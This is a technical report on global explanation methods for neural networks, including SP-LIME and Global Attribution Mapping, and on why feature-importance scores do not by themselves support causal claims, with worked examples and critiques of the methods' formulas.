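# Global explanation methods for neural networks and the limits of their causal interpretation

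## What global explanations report and what a causal claim would need

Global explanation methods summarise which inputs a trained machine-learning model relies on across a whole population of cases. People use them because many accurate models, especially neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can read directly from the model. The summary is often a ranking of important factors, which readers can easily interpret as a list of causes. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what "important" means and on whether the supposed effect is the model's output or an event in the world.

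A trained model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_p)$, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and returns an output $f(x)$, which is a number or a class. The outcome $Y$ is the real quantity the developers want the output to match, such as whether the patient has the flu. A loss function $L(Y, f(X))$ measures the error in each case, for example by squaring the difference between $Y$ and $f(X)$. Training adjusts the numbers inside $f$ until the average loss over many past cases is low, and it can use any regularity in those cases that lowers the loss, regardless of what produced it.

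A local attribution explains a single output by giving each feature a weight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this with a model that predicts flu for one patient: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), runs $f$ on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. Integrated gradients, a method for differentiable models such as neural networks, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature on the way:

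$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \partial_j f\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\, dt .$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_j f$ is the slope of the output in feature $j$ at that point. The weights sum to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and the baseline. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but traces the difference in output back through the network's layers using a rule much like the chain rule.

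An explanation of a single prediction can reveal a problem without showing how common it is across the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation of one message showed weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier needs to know how many of its outputs rest on words like these, and cannot read thousands of explanations to find out. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) gives other reasons to summarize explanations over a population: diagnosing faults in a model, finding better features to train on, and exposing bias.

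The newsgroup case also shows the difficulty with causal claims, because the word "Posting" helps make the program return "Atheism" but does not cause anyone to be an atheist.

### Three questions under one word

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort the meanings of "importance" by what makes a feature count as irrelevant. They define five such conditions, which this report groups under three questions.

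A feature $j$ is irrelevant, in one sense, if changing it never changes the output of $f$. Some function $g$ of the other features then gives $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every possible input $x$, where $x_{-j}$ is the input without feature $j$. Whether this holds depends only on $f$, so checking it requires no observations of the outcome.

A feature can be associated with the real outcome $Y$ on its own or given the other features. It is irrelevant in the first sense if it is statistically independent of $Y$, and in the second if it adds no information about $Y$ once the other features are known. A feature can be relevant in either sense and irrelevant in the other. For example, two switches may control one lamp so that flipping either one changes the light. If the second switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of the first carries no information about whether the lamp is on, but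 the two positions together determine whether it is. The predictive sense of importance also concerns association with the real outcome, because it compares the lowest loss achievable with and without the feature. Raskutti and colleagues prove that it agrees with association given the other features, provided that the class of models is rich enough and the loss scores the whole predicted distribution, not just a summary such as its mean.

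A causal claim is about whether changing a feature in the world would change the outcome. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if the distribution of $Y$ stays the same whatever value someone sets the feature to.

A model can use a feature that is not even associated with the outcome. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 20 random features to predict a target independent of all of them. With little training data, the model fitted the noise. SHAP, which divides each output among the features, showed that the model used them. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when a feature's values are shuffled, showed that none of them were relevant on fresh data. Both results were correct, because SHAP measured how much the model used the features and permutation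 importance measured how much they helped it predict the outcome.

### Ice cream, drownings and hot weather

Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but neither causes the other. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this stock example to model explanation, where changing the sales figure from low to high in the data raises the predicted number of drownings.

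Suppose half of all summer days at a lake are hot and half are cool. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days. The chance that somebody drowns is 10% on a hot day and 2% on a cool day, regardless of sales. Then 80% of the days with high sales are hot, so the chance of a drowning on a high-sales day is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$. On a low-sales day it is 3.6%. If a model trained on sales alone learns these proportions correctly, it will usefully predict a drowning risk of 8.4% when sales are high and 3.6% when they are low.

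If the town gave cones away every day, sales would rise but the weather would not change. Half the days would still be hot, so the chance of a drowning would be $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$. The chance would also be 6% if the town closed the stall.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose notation is standard in this field, writes the observed quantity as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. The quantity after the giveaway is $P(y \mid do(x))$. The expression $do(X = x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ from outside and, in the wording of *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), does so "overriding its natural causes". A causal graph records what those natural causes are, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For the lake it is

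ice cream sales ← hot weather → number of bathers → drownings.

Hot weather is a confounder of sales and drownings: a common cause, which makes them associated although neither affects the other. The number of bathers is a mediator, a variable through which the weather acts on drownings. To intervene on sales is to erase the arrow that runs into sales and leave the rest of the graph alone. For a graph in which a third variable $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and nothing else does, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the result as

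$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\, P(z).$$

The observed probability has the same form, with $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$. In the lake example, it weights hot days at 80%, their share of days with high sales, instead of 50%, their share of all days.

Pearl holds that claims about interventions cannot come from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". Once somebody has supplied the causal graph, however, his formula needs only observed frequencies. Randomisation is the other way to support such claims. If the town tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to give cones away, the weather no longer influences sales, and observing and intervening give the same result. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a feature's values are assigned at random, the feature is unassociated with the outcome if and only if it has no effect on it.

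The mediator produces a second kind of disagreement. Suppose the lake is crowded on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. Whatever the weather, the chance of a drowning is 11% when the lake is crowded and 1% when it is not. These figures reproduce the earlier 10% and 2%. If a model receives both weather and crowding and learns the proportions exactly, its predictions will not depend on the weather once crowding is given. Yet cooling the lake district would reduce drownings, because fewer people would swim. The table gives the answers for three exact models.

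| Feature, and what the model receives | Does changing the input change the output? | Associated with drownings on its own? | Associated given the model's other feature? | Would changing it in the world change drownings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (sales only) | Yes | Yes | No other feature | No |
| Sales (sales and weather) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weather (weather and crowding) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

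The last two rows match everywhere except in the final column. So a person who knew how the program used the feature, and knew its associations with the outcome in both versions, would still not know whether changing the feature would save a life. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, warns that a feature's importance does not imply a causal effect, even where a score of zero does establish that the feature adds no information given the others. Molnar and colleagues also point out that a model may rely on effects of the outcome as readily as on its causes. For example, the number of ambulances at the lake would predict drownings very well, but keeping the ambulances away would not prevent any drownings.

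The first column can also vary while the world stays the same. In an example adapted from Raskutti and colleagues, a dataset records each day's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One model converts the Fahrenheit figure to Celsius and averages the two, while another uses only the Celsius figure. Their outputs are identical for every real day, but if someone enters a false Fahrenheit figure, only the first model's output changes.

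The arrow from hot weather to drownings is itself a causal claim and needs its own evidence. In *Drowning and the Influence of Hot Weather*, Fralick, Denny and Redelmeier (2013) compared the temperature on the day of each of 1,243 drowning deaths in Ontario with the temperature at the same place a week earlier. This comparison holds the victim's age, health and swimming ability constant. Temperatures above 30°C were associated with a 69% higher risk (95% confidence interval 23% to 125%). *A climate sensitive-health risk*, a review of studies on aquatic injury, counts 17 studies that found risk rising with air temperature and one that did not. Estimates of the increase ranged from 2.06% to 7.2% per degree.

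Fralick and colleagues still decline to call the relation causal, partly because they did not know whether the victims had been near water on the comparison day. If the heat drew people to the lake, their presence there is a mediator, and the heat did contribute to the deaths. If a holiday weekend drew them and happened to be hot, the holiday confounds the comparison, and the study could not adjust for long weekends. The temperature records and death certificates would look the same in both cases.

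### The real feature and the number in the program

So far "changing the feature" has meant two things, and much of the dispute over causal readings of explanations comes from treating them as the same. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives them separate symbols. The real feature $\tilde{X}_j$ is a property of an object or situation, such as the litres of ice cream actually sold on Saturday. The input $X_j$ is the number that somebody enters into the program. In ordinary use the two are equal, but an analyst can enter any number without changing how much ice cream was sold.

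Inputs do cause outputs, in the full sense of the word: set the input from outside, and the output responds. Janzing and colleagues therefore apply the $do$ notation to the program itself. Fix a chosen set $T$ of inputs at the values $x_T$, let the remaining inputs $X_{\bar{T}}$ vary as they naturally do, and the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})].$$

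Anyone with the program and a sample of inputs can compute the right-hand side. This requires no causal graph of weather, sales and bathers, because the only causal fact it uses is that inputs determine the output. However, the output is "not a property of the external world". In the lake example, an intervention that changes the sales input from low to high raises the output of the model trained on sales alone from 3.6% to 8.4%, but the same intervention on real sales leaves the chance of a drowning at 6%.

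The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Cheng and colleagues use "model intervention effect" for the change in a prediction when a feature is altered, and they describe this effect as inherently associational because they are asking about the outcome. Janzing and colleagues, who are asking about the model's output, treat the same operation as a genuine intervention.

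Published work does not always distinguish what an explanation reports from a causal claim. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects claims from applied papers, including that a feature "caused the prediction", that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature "for the underlying phenomenon". The paper rejects all three unless strong assumptions about how the data arose hold. That seems too strict for the first two, which are about the prediction, because an analyst can test them by running the model on a different input. The claim about a one-unit change will often fail that test, since an attribution is not generally a rate of change. Running the model cannot test the third claim, which is about the underlying phenomenon.

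Among global methods, SP-LIME returns a few selected examples with their local attributions, Global Attribution Mapping returns clusters of similar attributions and the size of each cluster, and permutation importance returns one score per feature.

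## How SP-LIME selects a few explained predictions

SP-LIME explains many predictions separately with LIME, then chooses a few of those explanations for a person to read. SP stands for "submodular pick", and submodularity is a mathematical property of the score that guides the choice. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME and this selection step together. The selection step's only information about the model is the weights that LIME produces, so any fault in those weights carries over into the selection.

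### LIME step by step

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can read. A text classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers that a reader can't interpret, so LIME represents a message as a list with one entry per word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a photograph, each entry stands for a superpixel, a patch of similar adjoining pixels, which LIME either shows or greys out. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the extra step needed for tables of numbers. LIME divides the range of each feature into bins, four by default, that hold equal shares of the training data. An entry is 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the value in the case being explained. These lists are the interpretable representation, written $x'$ to distinguish it from the model's own input $x$.

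LIME makes an altered copy of a message by keeping a random number of its words, chosen at random, and deleting the others. Each copy has a list of ones and zeros $z'$ and a text $z$. LIME runs the model on $z$ to get $f(z)$, usually the probability of one class. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation in some of their experiments.

A proximity kernel sets how much each copy counts:

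$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02. A smaller width therefore makes the explanation more local.

Finally LIME fits a linear model $g(z')$, which gives each interpretable feature one weight, by making the weighted squared loss as small as possible:

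$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

LIME allows at most $K$ nonzero weights, because people can't take in hundreds of them. Searching every set of $K$ features would take too long, so LIME uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ features have nonzero weights, then refits the weights of those features without the penalty.

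Suppose a message consists of the words "Posting" and "God", and a classifier gives these probabilities of atheism: 0.90 for both words, 0.95 for "Posting" alone, 0.20 for "God" alone and 0.25 for an empty message. Adding 0.70 for "Posting" and −0.05 for "God" to a constant of 0.25 reproduces all four outputs. The explanation is this pair of weights, each of which equals the change in output when its word is added to the message.

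The weights match the effects of deleting each word only because the two words' effects add up. Suppose another classifier returns 0.95 when both words are present and 0.25 otherwise. Deleting either word from the full message lowers the output by 0.70, but a linear fit that counts the four texts equally gives each word a weight of 0.35. LIME intervenes on the classifier's input many times, but it reports a summary of those interventions, which need not equal the effect of any one change.

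Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this design. Superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear explanation will be faithful to it, although the user can check how well $g$ fits the model on the altered copies.

### Choosing which explanations to show

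Let $B$ be the budget, the number of explanations that a person is willing to read. SP-LIME runs LIME on all $n$ available cases and arranges the results in a matrix $W$, with one row per case and one column per interpretable feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight that feature $j$ received in case $i$. For text, the importance of a feature is the square root of its column sum:

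$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}} .$$

A word with a hundred times the total weight of another thus has only ten times its importance. The coverage of a set $V$ of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\; I_j .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. A feature counts once, however many of the chosen cases contain it. If "Posting" and "Host" explain the classification of two messages, the second message adds nothing to the coverage once the first is in $V$. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most $B$ cases with the highest coverage.

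Trying every set is infeasible at realistic sizes, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000. A fast exact method is also unlikely to exist, because the pick problem includes maximum coverage, the problem of choosing $B$ sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. A maximum coverage problem becomes a pick problem when each set is a row, each element is a column, and an entry is non-zero if the set contains the element. If the non-zero entries are scaled so that every column sums to 1, all importances are 1 and coverage is the size of the union. Maximum coverage is NP-hard, so the pick problem is too. This means that a fast method for solving every instance would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

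SP-LIME settles for a greedy search. It takes the case with the highest coverage, then the case that adds most to it, and continues until it has $B$. This works tolerably well because coverage is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. If $S$ is a subset of $T$, and case $i$ is in neither, then

$$c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S) \;\ge\; c(T \cup \{i\}) - c(T).$$

If $i$ would newly cover a feature when added to $T$, it would also newly cover that feature when added to the smaller subset $S$, so the gain from adding $i$ cannot increase as the set grows. Coverage is also monotone, because adding a case never lowers it.

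These two properties give the guarantee. Let $C^*$ be the best coverage that any $B$ cases can reach, and $c_t$ the coverage after $t$ greedy steps. Adding all $B$ cases of the best set to the current selection would raise coverage to at least $C^*$. By diminishing returns, their separate gains must sum to at least the shortfall $C^* - c_t$, so one of them must gain at least $(C^* - c_t)/B$. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that one. Every step therefore removes at least a fraction $1/B$ of the remaining shortfall, and after $B$ steps

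$$c_B \;\ge\; \Bigl[1 - \bigl(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\bigr)^B\Bigr]\, C^* \;\ge\; \Bigl(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\Bigr)\, C^* \approx 0.63\, C^* .$$

The bound is 75% for a budget of two and 67% for a budget of five. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% across all budgets unless every NP problem has a fast solution. Greedy selection typically does much better than the worst case. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) solved a similar covering problem exactly for 100 LIME explanations and a budget of five. On four datasets, the greedy answer averaged between 97% and 99% of the optimum.

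### A worked matrix

The guarantee concerns coverage, and high coverage does not always mean a useful selection. Take four cases and four features:

| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Coverage if picked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.76 |
| Importance | 1.31 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.10 | |

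A person with time for two explanations would learn most from A and C, but the greedy search picks D first. A feature counts as covered if its weight is above zero, and D has four such weights, all negligible. Because D alone covers every feature, no other case can add anything, and the algorithm chooses the second case arbitrarily. The search has found the true optimum for coverage here.

Rows like D can arise when many redundant words make a classifier so confident that deleting a few of them hardly changes its output.

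The limit $K$ reduces this effect. With $K = 10$, no single message can cover more than ten of the thousands of words in the vocabulary. But $K$ doesn't limit how small the weights can be. If $K = 2$ in the example and D keeps features 1 and 3, D covers 2.02 against 1.94 for A and still comes first. If D keeps features 3 and 4 instead, A comes first and D second, ahead of C. A threshold would deal with the problem more directly. If a weight has to exceed 0.05 to count, the greedy search picks A and then C. Coverage remains submodular, so the guarantee still holds, but someone has to choose the threshold.

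### What the selection leaves out

The entries of $W$ are absolute values, so the selection ignores signs. Suppose a word pushes one message towards "Atheism" with weight 0.8 and another towards "Christianity" with weight −0.8. Once the first message is selected, that word gives no further reason to select the second. The displayed explanations do include signs, so a reader who sees only the first message may wrongly conclude that the word always pushes towards "Atheism".

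The output also does not show how many cases each pick represents. Adding 500 copies of case B to the matrix raises the importance of feature 1 from 1.31 to about 20, but the reader sees neither the importance scores nor the copies. A pattern behind half of a model's predictions and a pattern behind only one can each occupy one place in the selection. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, classes SP-LIME among methods for finding which examples are representative of the model. The word "representative" overstates what SP-LIME does, because the score rewards variety of features and does not measure how common a case is.

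SP-LIME also doesn't use the true outcomes. It takes the cases, the model and the budget, so it would return the same selection even if every label in the dataset were wrong. In the newsgroup example, the reader has to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues' tests with simulated users and with people, in which SP-LIME's selections beat random ones, depended on that kind of knowledge.

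SP-LIME can also be slow, because it must explain every candidate prediction before selecting any. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation takes under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for Inception, an image-recognition network. At that speed, explaining 1,000 images would take about a week.

### Faults that the selection inherits from LIME

The kernel width has no obviously correct value. If it is very large, LIME fits one straight line to the whole model. If it is very small, only copies almost identical to the original count, and the fit has no variation from which to learn. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what happens between these extremes for a case where the right answer is obvious, a linear model $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$ on tabular data. With enough altered copies, their formula for the LIME weight of feature $j$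 amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j \,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr),$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the average value of the feature among copies that fall in the same bin as the original, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among the rest, both weighted by the kernel. The good news is that a feature the model ignores has $a_j = 0$ and so gets no weight. However, the bracket depends on the kernel width and on where the original value lies. For a bin in the middle of the range, copies outside it fall on both sides, and at one particular width their average can equal the average inside. The weight is then zero, however much the model depends on the feature.

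Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight further features that the model does not use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, only the first feature remained in the explanation. In $W$, the second would look like a feature the model does not use for that case. The critical width varies with the value being explained, so a width that hides a feature in one case may reveal it in another. Selecting from many cases therefore gives some protection. The analysis simplifies LIME slightly by measuring distance between the raw values rather than between the lists of ones and zeros, and by leaving out the penalty on the weights. They expect that the penalty would make features more likely to vanish.

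Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default implementation. It confirms that LIME ignores features that a linear model does not use, but finds misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees. The results for text and images are more encouraging. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models the weight of a superpixel resembles the sum of integrated gradients over its pixels.

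The other fault is sampling noise. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. In Garreau and von Luxburg's bound, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) guarantees a stable answer with a number of copies that grows in proportion to $d'^5\, 2^{4d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of interpretable features. Each additional feature therefore multiplies the number of copies required for this guarantee by more than 16. The theorem does not prove that fewer copies would fail, so it does not show that ordinary runs are unstable. But for a message of 100 words, the guarantee requires too many copies to be practical.

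SP-LIME is especially sensitive to noise because coverage counts every non-zero weight. In the ten-feature experiment, the eight unused features received small weights around zero, and without a limit $K$ each would count as covered. Even with $K = 6$, the explanation of a model that uses two features can include four unused ones. A second run may include different ones and so change which cases SP-LIME selects.

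Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogue several dozen variants of LIME, many of which address these faults. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically, balancing stability against accuracy of fit. S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs. DLIME replaces random copies with real cases from the same cluster of the training data. It is hard to say which works best, because Knab and colleagues found published code for only half of the methods, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

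### Later ways of combining LIME explanations

An alternative to selecting explanations is to average them. NormLIME, as Knab and colleagues describe it, runs LIME on many inputs and aggregates the weights into one global importance score per feature. A plain average counts poor local fits as much as good ones. To correct this, Zokaitytė (2025), in the Kaunas University of Technology master's thesis *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas*, weighted each explanation by its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the local linear fit reproduces. On three tabular datasets, this made the global scores more stable and brought them closer to the known coefficients of logistic regression models. Another strategy, which estimates the whole distribution of each feature's weights, ranked the features best (a rank correlation of 0.91 with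 the true coefficients) but did worse on other measures. Logistic regression is close to the linear case that LIME handles best, so these results probably overstate how well all the compared methods work. In SP-LIME, weighting by $R^2$ would change the importances but not which features count as covered.

*ExplainReduce* also selects a small set of explanations but defines coverage differently. Each local explanation is a small model, so it can predict the black-box output for cases other than the one it explains. Seppäläinen and colleagues count a case as covered if at least one chosen explanation predicts its output within a set tolerance. Their preferred version maximises a mixture of this coverage and average accuracy, using the same greedy search with the same 63% guarantee. A row like D then has no special advantage, because tiny weights on every feature do not help predict the output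 for other cases. The method also assigns every case to the chosen explanation that fits it best, so the user can see how many cases each explanation represents.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested *ExplainReduce* on twelve datasets, starting from 500 explanations in each. On the datasets they highlight, five explanations could come close to the accuracy of all 500 on new cases, and sometimes surpass it. *ExplainReduce* equalled or beat SP-LIME's selection throughout, and both took only seconds. The comparison somewhat favours *ExplainReduce*, because it scores the selections on how well they predict the model's outputs, which *ExplainReduce* optimises and SP-LIME does not. On census data about income, a single linear model for the whole population predicted the network's outputs on new people better than the full set of local explanations did, though its predictions fell within the tolerance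 for only about 60% of cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers learn more from *ExplainReduce*'s selections than from SP-LIME's.

The selection step still appears to lack an established solution for images. The columns of $W$ need to mean the same thing in every row, as words do, but the third superpixel of one photograph does not correspond to the third superpixel of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but did not develop the idea. The image variants in Knab and colleagues' catalogue mostly change how LIME divides, samples or explains a single picture. NormLIME is listed as suitable for images, but it produces importance scores and does not choose examples. *ExplainReduce* can compute its coverage without matching columns, but it needs explanations that can make predictions for other cases, which a list of weights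 on one photograph's patches cannot do. All twelve of its test datasets are tables.

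## How Global Attribution Mapping groups explanations into subpopulations

SP-LIME does not report how many cases each selected explanation represents. Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which Ibrahim and colleagues developed mainly at the bank Capital One, does this by sorting all the explanations into groups. It shows one explanation from each group, with the group's size and a list of its members. The idea is useful, but the formulas GAM uses to compare explanations are flawed and can put cases with opposite explanations in the same group.

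### From attributions to weighted rankings

GAM starts from a table of local attributions, with one row per case and one column per feature. The attributions can come from LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or any other technique that gives every feature a weight. GAM does not run the model or use the true outcomes. Capital One's released software, *GAM (Global Attribution Mapping)*, reads the table from a file, and its example specifies only a distance measure and the number of groups.

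The first step turns each attribution into shares. If $a_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in one case, its share is

$$\sigma_w(i) = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|} .$$

Suppose an explanation of a flu model's output for one patient gives weights of 0.25 for fever, −0.15 for fatigue and 0.10 for headache. GAM converts these to shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which no longer show that fatigue counted against flu or how large the weights were overall. Case D in the SP-LIME example had four negligible weights of 0.01, and GAM converts them to shares of 0.25 each, as it would four weights of 0.9.

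GAM then ranks the features by share, with $\sigma(i) = 1$ for the feature with the largest share. It keeps both the ranks and the shares, which Ibrahim and colleagues together call a weighted ranking. They restrict the method to features that are meaningful on their own, such as symptoms but not single pixels.

### Two formulas for distance

GAM groups similar explanations by measuring the distance between each pair. The paper offers two distance formulas, each a weighted version of a classic statistic for comparing rankings. In both, a feature's weight is the product of its shares in the two explanations, $w_i = \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)$.

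The weighted Kendall's tau distance goes through every pair of features and adds a penalty when the two explanations rank the pair in opposite orders:

$$d_K(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \,\mathbb{1}\bigl[(\pi(i)-\pi(j))(\sigma(i)-\sigma(j)) < 0\bigr] .$$

The weighted Spearman's rho squared distance looks at one feature at a time and penalises the square of the difference between its two ranks:

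$$d_S(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i} w_i \,\bigl(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\bigr)^2 .$$

A second flu patient has shares of 0.20 for fever, 0.50 for fatigue and 0.30 for headache. Multiplying these by the first patient's shares gives weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.06. The two explanations rank fever and fatigue in opposite orders, which adds $0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.015$ to the Kendall distance. They also rank fever and headache in opposite orders, which adds $0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.006$. Both rank fatigue above headache, so that pair adds nothing and the total is 0.021. For the Spearman distance, fever moves by two places and the other symptoms by one each. Squaring these moves and multiplying them by the weights gives $0.10 \times 4 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61$.

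With $p$ features, the Kendall formula requires checking $p(p-1)/2$ pairs, so its running time grows with $p^2$. For 10,000 features, that is about 50 million checks. The Spearman formula only requires sorting the features, which takes time of order $p \log p$. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Spearman for large problems because it is faster and tends to make the differences between explanations more pronounced. They value Kendall for its statistical properties. However, a merge sort that keeps running totals of the weights can compute the same Kendall sum in time of order $p \log p$.

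With either formula, GAM computes a distance for every pair of explanations, which means 499,500 distances for 1,000 cases and about 50 million for 10,000.

### Grouping the explanations

GAM groups the explanations with K-medoids, a clustering algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its members, the medoid. The user chooses the number of clusters $K$, and the algorithm picks $K$ explanations at random as the initial medoids. It assigns every explanation to the nearest medoid. Within each cluster, the member with the smallest total distance to the others then becomes the new medoid. The algorithm repeats these two steps until nothing changes or it reaches a set number of rounds.

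Ibrahim and colleagues say each round takes time of order $n(n-K)^2$ for $n$ cases. That looks too high, because the steps they list need only about $n^2$ additions once the distances are stored. The algorithm starts from a random choice, so the final clusters may not be the best possible, and it has no guarantee like the 63% one for SP-LIME.

A medoid has an advantage over an average because it is the explanation of an actual case, so the analyst can look up that case's input. Averaging (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would give (0.5, 0.5), which may not describe any actual case.

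Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score as a starting point for choosing $K$. For case $i$, let $a_i$ now be its average distance to the rest of its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} ,$$

which is close to 1 when the case is much nearer to its own cluster and negative when it is nearer to another. The analyst runs GAM with several values of $K$ and prefers the one with the highest average. On the Iris data, measurements of three species of flower, the average was 0.65 for two clusters, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. The score has no value for $K = 1$, so it can never show that a population has no subgroups.

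### Neither distance is a metric

Ibrahim and colleagues state that the weighted Kendall distance is "a proper distance metric". Under a metric, the distance between two objects is the same in both directions and is zero only if they are identical. A metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two objects can't be longer than the distance by way of a third.

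GAM's formula is the same in both directions. But it is zero whenever two explanations rank the features identically, whatever the shares, so it could at best be a metric between rankings. Two features are enough to show that the triangle inequality fails as well:

| From | To | Kendall distance | Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.0081 | 0.18 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0625 | 0.50 |
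| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.0225 | 0.49 |

Under the Kendall formula, the distance from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.51, 0.49) is 0.0225. The distance from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) is 0.0081, and the distance from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.51, 0.49) is 0. The formula violates the triangle inequality because the direct distance is larger than the sum of the other two. The Spearman formula also violates it for these three explanations, with a direct distance of 0.49 and a sum of 0.18.

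The first two rows are more worrying than the triangle inequality. Explanations that put 90% of the weight on opposite features come out nearly eight times closer, by the Kendall formula, than explanations that barely differ. This is not an accident of the numbers. If two explanations give feature 1 shares of $a$ and $b$ and rank the features in opposite orders, the Kendall distance between them is

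$$a(1-a) \times b(1-b).$$

Each factor is largest when the share is one half, so the formula's value is highest for pairs of near-ties, where the change of order matters least. The value approaches zero as the two explanations become completely opposed.

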